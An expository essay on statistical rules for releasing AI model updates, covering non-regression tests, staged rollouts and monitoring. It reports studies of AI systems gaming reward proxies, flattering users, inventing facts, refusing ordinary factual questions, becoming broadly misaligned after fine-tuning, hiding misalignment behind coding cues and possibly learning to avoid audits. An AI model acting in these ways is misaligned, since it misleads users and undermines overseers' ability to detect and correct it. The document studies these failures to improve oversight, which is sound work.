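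The update would probably have passed a non-regression test on the metrics then in use. OpenAI published no figures, but suppose the A/B test collected 100,000 ratings for each model and the share of thumbs-up rose from 80% to 82%. The 95% lower bound on the gain would be 1.7 points, so the update would pass even with no tolerance for loss. "Generally good" offline results could include a few scores that were flat or slightly down, and a developer who required every metric to pass might have refused the update because of them. But that requirement would also have stopped many harmless updates, and it would not have shown that this one was sycophantic.

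A test with a sycophancy measure would very likely have stopped the update. Suppose the developer used 500 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or a false belief, and tolerated a rise of 3 percentage points in how often the model endorses it. The incumbent endorses it 10% of the time and the candidate 20%. If the two models' answers vary independently, the candidate has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. With 500 prompts, the test would also reject a candidate exactly as sycophantic as the incumbent about half the time, but with 2,000 prompts that candidate would pass 94% of the time.

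In this case, what OpenAI measured mattered more than which rule it followed. The expected-improvement rule could have used the same measure of sycophancy, but the developer would have needed to decide how much it counts. If an update raised thumbs-up by 2 points and sycophancy by 10, the developer would refuse it only if a point of sycophancy counted more than a fifth as much as a point of thumbs-up. The measure would also have to cover the right behaviour, since factual questions alone might not reveal that a model encourages impulsive decisions.

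### Why more test data does not help

The measured gain from an update has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + change in the proxy's error + sampling noise.

If a proxy overrates the current model and the candidate by the same amount, the error cancels when their scores are compared. But the proxy exaggerates the improvement if it overrates the candidate more, which is likely when training has rewarded the candidate for scoring well on that proxy. Using more test prompts reduces sampling noise but not this bias.

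Suppose a candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent, but its proxy score is 3 points too high, so it appears 1 point better. Per-prompt score differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how often each rule releases this candidate when the tolerated loss is zero.

| Test prompts | Release if the estimate is positive | Release if the 95% lower bound is positive |
|---|---|---|
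| 100 | 69% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 47% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.96% |

With a small test set, the expected-improvement rule releases the bad candidate more often than the stricter rule does, mainly because the stricter rule refuses most candidates of every kind. With a large test set, both rules nearly always release the bad candidate. The stricter rule's failure is then more misleading, because the developer has stated a 5% limit that outsiders may rely on.

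### Reward over-optimisation

When training pushes hard enough against a reward model, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality first rises and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its output, which they called the gold score, as the true standard, and used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

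Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the curve was d · (a − b · d).

Under these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

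In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty helped only by stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

They distinguish two main causes. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

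expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise).

Noise alone makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain, but never turns it into a loss. The true score falls because training makes the model produce responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to answers that are far too long.

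*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, uses the example of a model with three possible responses. Two are common, each given 49% of the time, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is given 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly but gives the rare one the highest score. Average acceptability starts at 0.74 and would fall to 0.40 if training put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. A check of the reward model on the original responses would look reassuring, because it is right about 98% of them.

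Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preference data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persistent across these methods, RLHF and best-of-n selection.

### A plateau in quality can hide large changes

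In recent experiments with a KL penalty, true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models built on Qwen or Llama, and averaged two larger reward models to get a gold score. At the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. A developer comparing checkpoints by proxy score would choose a late one, whether the target was low regression risk or high expected improvement.

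The models' behaviour changed a lot even when the gold score stayed flat. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the models about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. The Qwen-based proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95%. The Llama-based proxy gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it invented much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. An average over general prompts would not have shown either change.

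Training the reward model on more preference data helps, unlike adding more test prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this effect. In the best-of-64 sampling experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the unbacked share of the proxy gain fell from 42% with 5,000 preference pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

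### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that seems unrelated to the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

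Later work found the effect with other training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data.

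Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Measurement of the effect is disputed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless preferences, which is close to some published rates for harmful data.

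Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised models' compliance with harmful test requests from 0% to more than 52%. This was true even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with safety training.

A test of only the training task misses all this because the model does well at that task. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. More training added the last few per cent and made the model broadly misaligned. A developer who used only the task score would prefer the later checkpoint under both rules. A developer who also measured alignment could stop early, which in five of the seven affected runs would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task skill.

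### Many separate measures

An obvious response is to measure more things. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. They express each change as a share of how much worse the behaviour could have become.

The usual eight-question misalignment rate was 0.00 for models trained on insecure code or on one set of bad mathematics answers. Yet the code data raised discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics data raised deception by 0.31. A rise of 0.31 would take a model from 50% deceptive answers to about 65%. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The misalignment rate was still a fair guide to the average change across all eight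 behaviours, with a correlation of 0.84.

Measuring behaviors such as helpfulness and deception separately helps most directly with limiting regression risk, because the developer can set a limit on each measure. However, every extra limit makes it more likely that a good update will fail by chance. If the target is expected improvement, the developer has to weight the measures, and a gain in helpfulness can still offset a rise in deception.

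Even a long list of measures can miss a behaviour if the prompts do not trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3%.

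The same problem affects repairs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 harmless examples, models could pass the standard test and still be misaligned on prompts with coding cues. Such a model would pass a non-regression test that used only the standard questions. A limit on changes outside an update's declared scope would also miss the misalignment if its test prompts lacked those cues. Developers can reduce the risk by writing some test prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data in format and subject but ask about something else.

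### Pessimism about reward models

Another reply is to lower the score of any response that the reward model may have misjudged. A developer can estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that common ways of combining them are special cases or approximations of one formula:

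cautious reward = −β · ln[average of exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the reward models' scores r. A large β gives nearly the ordinary mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, while all ten score a second response 1. The first response has the higher mean score, 1.2 compared with 1. But with β = 1, its cautious reward is −0.46 and the second response's is still 1, so training favours the second response.

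*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) proves that allowing for variance in this general way cannot raise the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one. In the paper's example with three possible responses, allowing for variance cut that chance from 39% to 0.15%. Part of the benefit comes from making smaller changes, since the proof compares the ordinary method with a cautious one that may not move further from the starting policy than the ordinary method does.

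The same idea applies to a release decision. If the developer's uncertainty about the change in the proxy's error has a standard deviation of τ, the lower bound becomes

L = Δ̂ − z · √(σ² + τ²).

With an estimated gain of 3 points, σ = 0.5 and τ = 2, including τ lowers L from 2.2 to −0.4. Using a hundred times as many test prompts would raise L only to −0.3. The expected gain is still 3 points, so the expected-improvement rule would release the update. If past updates show that the proxy overstates gains by an average of one point, the developer should subtract one point from the estimated gain under both rules.

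This approach can fail because reward models can agree and all be wrong. The proof by Banerjee and colleagues assumes that errors are independent and average zero. Ten reward models trained on ratings from users who like agreement would all overrate flattery, which would make τ look small. For this reason, ensembles would probably not have caught the GPT-4o problem. Wang, Du and colleagues also tried using the lower of two proxies' scores as the reward, with the proxies built on different model families. Other models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% when training used one proxy.

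### Reviewers who can block a release

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's testers did, but the company had no rule that gave their doubts enough weight. Their one correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are, because OpenAI has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Suppose 10 of every 100 updates that pass all the metrics are bad in some unmeasured way, and reviewers object to 60% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. Blocking every update they object to would stop 6 bad updates and about 13 good ones. Bad releases would fall from 10 to 4 per 100 attempts, which is under a 5% limit. A developer maximising expected improvement would instead treat an objection as evidence that raises the chance the update is bad from 10% to 31%. Blocking is worthwhile for that developer if the average bad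 update does more than 2.25 times as much harm as the average good one does good.

These numbers are invented, but a developer could get real ones by recording every reviewer's verdict before release, including approvals. Reviewers would also need to know what to look for. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed the change in GPT-4o but worried mainly about its style.

### Held-out audits

An audit compares the proxy with a more trusted judgement on a sample of cases. Suppose the proxy shows a gain of 1 point on 10,000 prompts, with a standard error of 0.2. Experts then grade both models' answers to 400 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the proxy overstated the gain by 3 points, with a standard error of 1. The corrected gain is 1 − 3 = −2 points, with a standard error of about 1.02, so the update would now fail both rules. This method needs expert grading, which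 takes more work than proxy scoring, on only a few prompts. It also corrects for shared bias, which an ensemble cannot do.

The audit also shows that extra money is better spent on auditing more prompts than on scoring more automatically. Quadrupling the number of audited prompts would cut the standard error of the corrected gain roughly in half, while another 90,000 automatically scored prompts would barely change it.

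Audits can also improve training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on a random share of training responses, and added a penalty when the proxy had overstated quality by too much. They held the product of audit probability and penalty size constant. When they audited 2% of responses with large penalties, judges preferred the trained model to the original 67% of the time, no better than without audits. When they audited 20% with small penalties, the figure was 71%.

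They also tried auditing only the responses on which two proxies disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Disagreements just below that amount became slightly more common than expected, which may mean the model was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random auditing could be due to chance. A developer who uses the audit to decide on a release should therefore keep it out of training and out of the choice between candidates. The experts also have to judge responses better than the proxy does. Experts who quickly rate single answers may prefer flattery, as users did.

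### Checking certificates against later judgement

No published study seems to have measured how often updates that pass a non-regression test on proxies also seem no worse to people later. The nearest evidence is a comparison of proxy metrics, cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), in which a reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted how RLHF turned out. That helps a developer choose a reward model, but it doesn't give an error rate for release decisions.

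To measure that rate, a developer would record each test result and tolerance before release. Some weeks later, people would compare the candidate with the old incumbent on new prompts and in long conversations, without knowing which model was which. They would need to judge the consequences of the advice as well as whether they liked it, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model. The developer would then count how many certified updates people judged worse by more than the tolerance. Comparing refused candidates in the same way would show how many improvements the test had blocked.

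By the rule of three, developers would need about 60 certified updates with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 5%. A product with five major updates a year would take 12 years to reach that number. Developers could shorten this by pooling their records, or by testing the many smaller training changes they combine into each update. They would also need a separate study of updates trained directly on the proxy used in the test, since those are most likely to have exploited the proxy's errors.

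## Whether a bad update can be caught and reversed after release

A developer who can withdraw a bad update within hours can tolerate more mistakes than one who can't. If every mistake is small, quickly noticed and easily undone, the chance of making one hardly matters, and the developer should judge updates by their average results.

In the first example, update A's expected gain of 3 points consists of 3.52 points from the outcomes in which it is better than the incumbent, minus 0.52 points from those in which it is worse. If the developer could spot a worse model immediately and restore the incumbent, A would avoid that loss and be worth 3.52 points, while update B's value would rise only from 1 point to 1.004. Easy reversal therefore favours uncertain updates. The case for a strict limit on regression risk depends on how far real monitoring falls short of this ideal.

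### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* states the argument most clearly. It simplifies the problem of aligning AI with human wishes by leaving out sudden catastrophes. In Christiano's sense, the stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much and only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. The developer can then keep collecting data and retraining. A model may handle new kinds of input badly for a while, but those mistakes do little harm in total.

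Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, within

a constant × ρ · k · √T.

Here ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, T is the total number of decisions, and k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before a model trained on the latest data can replace it. Suppose the constant and ρ are both 1, and k is 1,000. After a million decisions, the limit on the shortfall is a million, which is no lower than the largest possible total loss, so it rules nothing out. After 10 billion decisions, the limit is 100 million, or 1% of the largest possible total loss.

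This reasoning requires that no short run of decisions can do lasting damage. In particular, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. The developer also has to score decisions correctly, and Christiano concedes that nobody can compute their true value, partly because the feedback may take years. The proof covers only convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks are not convex, but Christiano argues informally that a similar limit should hold for them.

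Christiano also raises the objection that low stakes may not be safe, because a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand, even if no single decision matters much. Applying the formula to release decisions raises another problem, since it compares the system with an aligned model and not with the version being replaced. Any one update may therefore be worse than the previous version, as long as the total shortfall stays small.

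For an update, the product ρk corresponds to the harm a bad model can do before the developer withdraws it. A developer can reduce that harm by noticing the problem sooner or by sending fewer conversations to the new model at first.

### Staged rollouts

A developer can begin with shadow running, in which the updated model answers copies of real requests but users see only the current model's answers. This reveals crashes, slow responses and changes in how often the model refuses, but not how users would react to the new answers, which they never see.

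In a canary test, the developer gives the update to a small, randomly chosen group of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes such a system at Uber. In its example, a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version, and the system continuously compares the two groups. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and the feature can be turned off for everyone, either by them or automatically.

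The absence of an alert may only mean that the group is too small, so Uber's framework has a separate rule for expanding. The simplest is a fixed timetable. A power-based rule chooses a group large enough to detect a loss of a stated size. A risk-based rule expands only as far as

P(total loss among exposed users ≥ C, given the data) ≤ R

allows, where C is the largest acceptable total loss and R is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Suppose C is 1,000 lost trips and R is 10%, and the estimated effect on the share of users who take a trip is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. There is then a 10% chance that the true loss is more than 0.64 points, so the rule allows about 156,000 exposed users in total. Halving the uncertainty would double that number. This rule resembles a limit on regression risk, but it limits total harm and uses a posterior probability, so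 it depends on a prior.

Zhao and colleagues at Uber tested the rules on real data. They simulated a fault in 200 trials by adding an artificial change of about 5%, and ran another 200 without one.

| Expansion rule | Average hours to detect the fault | Trials in which the loss exceeded C | Average hours to full release without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow timetable | 58 | 12% | 67 |
| Fast timetable | 52 | 22% | 63 |
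| Power-based | 54 | 14% | 60 |
| Risk-based (R = 10%) | 44 | 12% | 52 |

The risk-based rule came close to its stated limit and was the fastest in both situations. The slow timetable was as safe as the risk-based rule here and safer on simulated data, where it exceeded C in 5% of trials and the risk-based rule did so in 10%.

Releasing an update to a small group first can be riskier than starting with a larger one. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, give the example of a change at LinkedIn that cuts revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks on 10% of users loses 40% more revenue in total than running it for two days on 50%, and still doesn't provide enough data to detect the drop. They recommend expanding quickly to 50%, where the comparison is most precise, and staying there for at least a week.

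Xu and colleagues made their algorithm for the early stages deliberately lenient, on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. It allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a change to more users when its risk is above the limit, but only a 1% chance of blocking one whose risk is acceptable. If the evidence is still inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends expanding, and the 20% cap doesn't cover these default expansions. The no-detected-harm gate also favours the candidate when the evidence is inconclusive.

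Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments. It would have stopped 29% of them before the 50% stage and roughly halved the time the others took to reach it. In a separate check, the algorithm cleared 58% of the experiments after one day at 5% of users, and all of those would still have passed after a week. A harm that takes a month to appear would be missing from both the one-day and one-week results, so their agreement shows that the algorithm's decisions were stable but not that they were correct.

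### Repeated checks

With an ordinary statistical test, every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. When there is no difference between the models, a developer who tests at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With unlimited checks, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. Rerunning a non-inferiority test until the candidate passes is more dangerous, because the developer then has far more than a 5% chance of approving a model whose regression slightly exceeds the tolerance.

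In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) showed how repeated checks can cause false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions and tested for a difference at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none.

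A simple sequential test can divide a 5% error level among the checks by giving check j a share of 5%/(j(j + 1)). The first check then uses 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many checks there are. Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient method, but it still needs more observations than a test with a single check. Suppose they want to estimate what share of users wait less than any given time for a video. After 1,000 observations, an ordinary 95% margin for the whole curve is 4.3 percentage points either way. The margin that holds at every check is 8.7 points, so equal precision takes about four times as many observations.

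At Netflix, the test ends with an alarm when the data show that the new version is worse, and with approval when they show that any harm is below a stated tolerance. The approval condition is a non-inferiority test on live traffic. Without it, a test of a harmless version would usually run forever. The method also compares whole distributions, so it can detect very long delays for a few users even when the average is unchanged.

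In one case, a new version made videos start more slowly, and the test detected this in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on several devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's older method would have taken at least 30 minutes. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that removing variation that other data can predict makes canary tests even faster.

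After releasing an update, a developer of language models could detect crashes or empty answers within seconds, but it may take weeks to learn whether the model gave someone bad medical advice.

### How many people a rare harm reaches

Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day, each with a different user, and the developer sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the candidate. The incumbent causes a certain serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the candidate in 2. The developer should expect two harms a day in the candidate's conversations, instead of the one that the incumbent would cause. Assume for now that someone reports every harm at once, and that the developer knows the incumbent's rate from the rest of the traffic.

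Ten days are enough for a single test with a 5% error level and at least 80% power. In that time, the incumbent would cause an expected 10 harms, with a 4.9% chance of 16 or more, while the candidate would cause an expected 20, with an 84% chance of 16 or more. A developer who withdraws the candidate if it has caused 16 or more harms therefore meets both requirements. Over the ten days, the candidate will have harmed about 20 people, 10 more than the incumbent would have.

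To check continuously, the developer can use a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed harms at the doubled rate by their probability at the old rate. After d days and x harms, it is

2ˣ · e⁻ᵈ.

The developer withdraws the candidate when this ratio reaches 20. If the rate has not changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Reaching 20 takes 6 harms by the end of the first day, 12 by day 5 or 19 by day 10. The day 10 figure is higher than the 16 in the single test, but the developer can stop a very bad model much sooner. If the rate has doubled, the ratio will eventually reach 20, after an average of 8.4 days and 17 harmed users.

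The average of 17 is the same for any group size, because a larger group just reaches the required number of harms sooner. A small group is better when reports arrive late.

| Candidate's share of conversations | Average time to an alarm, instant reports | Users harmed, instant reports | Users harmed, reports seven days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4 days | 17 | 31 |
| 10% | 20 hours | 17 | 157 |
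| 100% | 2 hours | 17 | 1,417 |

Detection is also slower if people don't report every harm. If they report only a fifth of harms, but do so immediately, a developer with 1% of traffic on the candidate would need 42 days on average to detect the problem, and 84 people would be harmed in that time.

False reports can be an even bigger problem. Suppose the developer uses an automatic classifier that catches every harm but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. The bad update would raise the number of flags from about 101 to about 102 a day, and the developer would need about 630 days to confirm the difference with a single test at the same error level and 80% power. To avoid this delay, people would have to read about 100 flagged conversations a day.

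Harming 17 users might be acceptable if each lost an hour's work, but not if the model encouraged them to hurt themselves. By the earlier calculation, ruling out such a doubling before release would take about 1.2 million responses from each model, but it would expose no users to the harm.

### Safe exploration from logged data

A developer can also require good evidence from existing records before any user sees the new model. Researchers have studied this for contextual bandits, problems in which a system chooses an action in a given situation and receives the reward for that action only. A search engine, for example, records which displayed results people clicked, but not what they would have clicked in a different list.

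*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposes an algorithm called SEA. SEA keeps the current policy running while it trains a new one on the current policy's records, and it uses importance weights to estimate both policies' scores. It deploys the new policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's score is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's score. The new policy then tries actions the old one rarely took, which provides evidence the old records lacked.

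With each confidence bound set at 95%, the chance of deploying a worse policy at any single check is at most 10%. SEA checks after every round, and the theorem doesn't limit that chance over the whole run. In the experiments, though, SEA never deployed a worse policy.

Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version of SEA that ignores the bounds and deploys the new policy whenever its estimated average is at least as high, much like the expected-improvement rule applied to raw estimates. It was as safe as SEA in every experiment and often improved faster. After 10,000 rounds of sorting newsgroup posts by topic with accurate feedback, it had produced 1,936 more correct labels than the initial policy, compared with 1,083 more for SEA. The initial policies were deliberately weak, trained on 1% or less of the training data, so this was an easy setting for a lenient rule.

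When simulated users clicked almost at random, however, neither version made meaningful progress on three document collections in 10 million rounds. A method that explored without safeguards improved greatly on two of them, but on the third it did worse than the initial policy for almost the whole run. The safeguard prevented that loss, but it also prevented the gains on the other two.

Importance weights for long text responses are too unstable for this method. It is better suited to smaller choices, such as which of several models should answer a request.

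### Developers' release practice

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's tests, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It reported that the models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but that there were some regressions in how they responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic released the models, explaining that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with these problems.

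A rule against any loss on any slice would have blocked the model without the new prompt, but perhaps not with it. The distinction matters because businesses that use a model through Anthropic's API write their own system prompts, so a prompt fix on claude.ai doesn't automatically protect their users.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports that the model "performs similarly to our previous models" on these topics. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) bases part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk to be very low, and found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had "no new concerning alignment properties". These comparisons resemble non-inferiority judgements, but they are not acceptance rules, because they don't specify a tolerance or an error level. OpenAI's 2025 decision to let problems with a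 model's behaviour block a launch is closer to a rule, although it still relies on judgement.

Anthropic also releases some models in two forms. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Restricting access to Mythos 5.1 reduces exposure, as releasing to a small group first does, but its users aren't a random sample, so their experience can't provide a fair comparison.

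### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved fine-tuning.

| Change | Time in place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 34 days | Users found the tool less intelligent |
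| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 15 days | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the model became forgetful |
| A system prompt limiting the length of responses | 4 days | Coding quality fell, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic undid the changes easily but was slow to find the causes. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its tests and staff did not initially reproduce the problems. The prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop.

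The lower reasoning effort lasted longest because Anthropic did not reverse it when users first complained, soon after the change. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default only after more complaints. An early warning helps only if the developer acts on it. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

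Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025, again unrelated to training. The company normally deployed changes to small canary groups first, but this did not catch the bugs. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and a later change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests did not reveal the damage, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

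These cases suggest that a moderate drop in quality affecting some users can last for weeks. Developers may find more obvious faults sooner. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. The cases don't show how often fine-tuning makes a model worse, but a developer would rely on the same tests and complaints to notice a bad fine-tuning update.

### What a rollback cannot undo

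A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them, because anyone with a copy can keep using it. The developer could first offer the model through a hosted service and watch for problems, but this would miss problems that arise when people fine-tune the published weights or remove the safeguards.

Some harms continue after the model that caused them is withdrawn. If a candidate writes code with a subtle security flaw, attackers may not exploit it until a year later, and restoring the incumbent won't repair programs already built with that code. Other harms never appear in user reports. Someone who follows persuasive but wrong advice may never learn that it was wrong, and someone who gets instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain. A small first group of users may also never enter the prompts that trigger a fault, such as the coding cues that revealed hidden misalignment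 in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Users also change their behaviour over time. Xu and colleagues found that the effects of many new features at LinkedIn faded as people got used to them. When they expect a slow change, they recommend keeping a small group, such as 5% of users, on the old version for more than a month. Harm from a language model may instead grow as people come to rely on its advice or find ways around its safeguards. A first week without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that benefits will last or that harm won't grow.

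A rollback can itself do harm. It may break software that customers have adapted to the new model, and users may lose improvements that came in the same update. These risks give the developer a reason to hesitate, which keeps the bad model in use for longer.

### Measuring the monitor

To find out whether monitoring could replace a pre-release test, a developer could introduce known faults and see how long its monitoring staff take to notice them. The staff should not know which faults to expect. For mild faults, such as a few more arithmetic mistakes, the developer could give a slightly worse model to volunteers who had agreed to take part without knowing when the fault would appear. For dangerous faults, it could add simulated conversations and complaints to the monitoring data, so that no real user was at risk. For each fault, the developer would record how many people it reached, or would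 have reached, before someone reported it and withdrew the model.

The developer would also need to use real updates to compare monitoring with testing. It would run the usual test on every candidate, withhold the result from the rollout team, and release the candidate in stages unless the test found a danger too serious to allow. Monitoring could replace the test for a given kind of harm if it caught the same faults and if the damage before withdrawal was smaller than the burden of testing and delay. By the rule of three, catching 60 introduced faults without a miss would show that monitoring misses fewer than about 5% of similar faults. That result would not cover harms that people never report or that take years to appear, so the developer would still have to test for those before release.

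## Whether the incumbent is a sound baseline, and what happens over many updates

A developer who can't show that an update is acceptable keeps the incumbent, assuming this is safe. Under a rule that limits regression, it is safe by definition, because keeping the incumbent never counts as a regression, however much harm the incumbent does. The rule therefore protects what the incumbent already does well but leaves its faults in place.

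### Waiting for proof that a repair works

Suppose users start 100,000 conversations a month about medication, and the incumbent gives dangerous advice in 1% of them. The developer trains a repaired model and grades about 7,000 test conversations from each model. The repaired model gives dangerous advice in 0.8%, an improvement of 0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.16. The 95% lower bound on the improvement is −0.06 points, so a developer with no tolerance for loss keeps the incumbent.

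With a flat prior, there is an 11% chance that the repair makes things worse. The expected harm on each side, per month, is:

| | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Prevented by releasing the repair, from outcomes in which it is better | 208 |
| Added by releasing the repair, from outcomes in which it is worse | 8 |

Each month of waiting therefore leads to about 200 more dangerous answers than releasing the repair would. Refusing to release it makes sense only if a dangerous answer from the new model counts about 26 times as much as one from the old model. To have an 80% chance of certifying a repair this good, the developer would need about 27,500 graded conversations with each model. If the extra grading takes three months, the delay would lead to an expected 600 additional dangerous answers. A developer whose earlier repairs had effects scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of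 0.16 points, would halve the estimates of 200 and 600 but still expect the repair to help.

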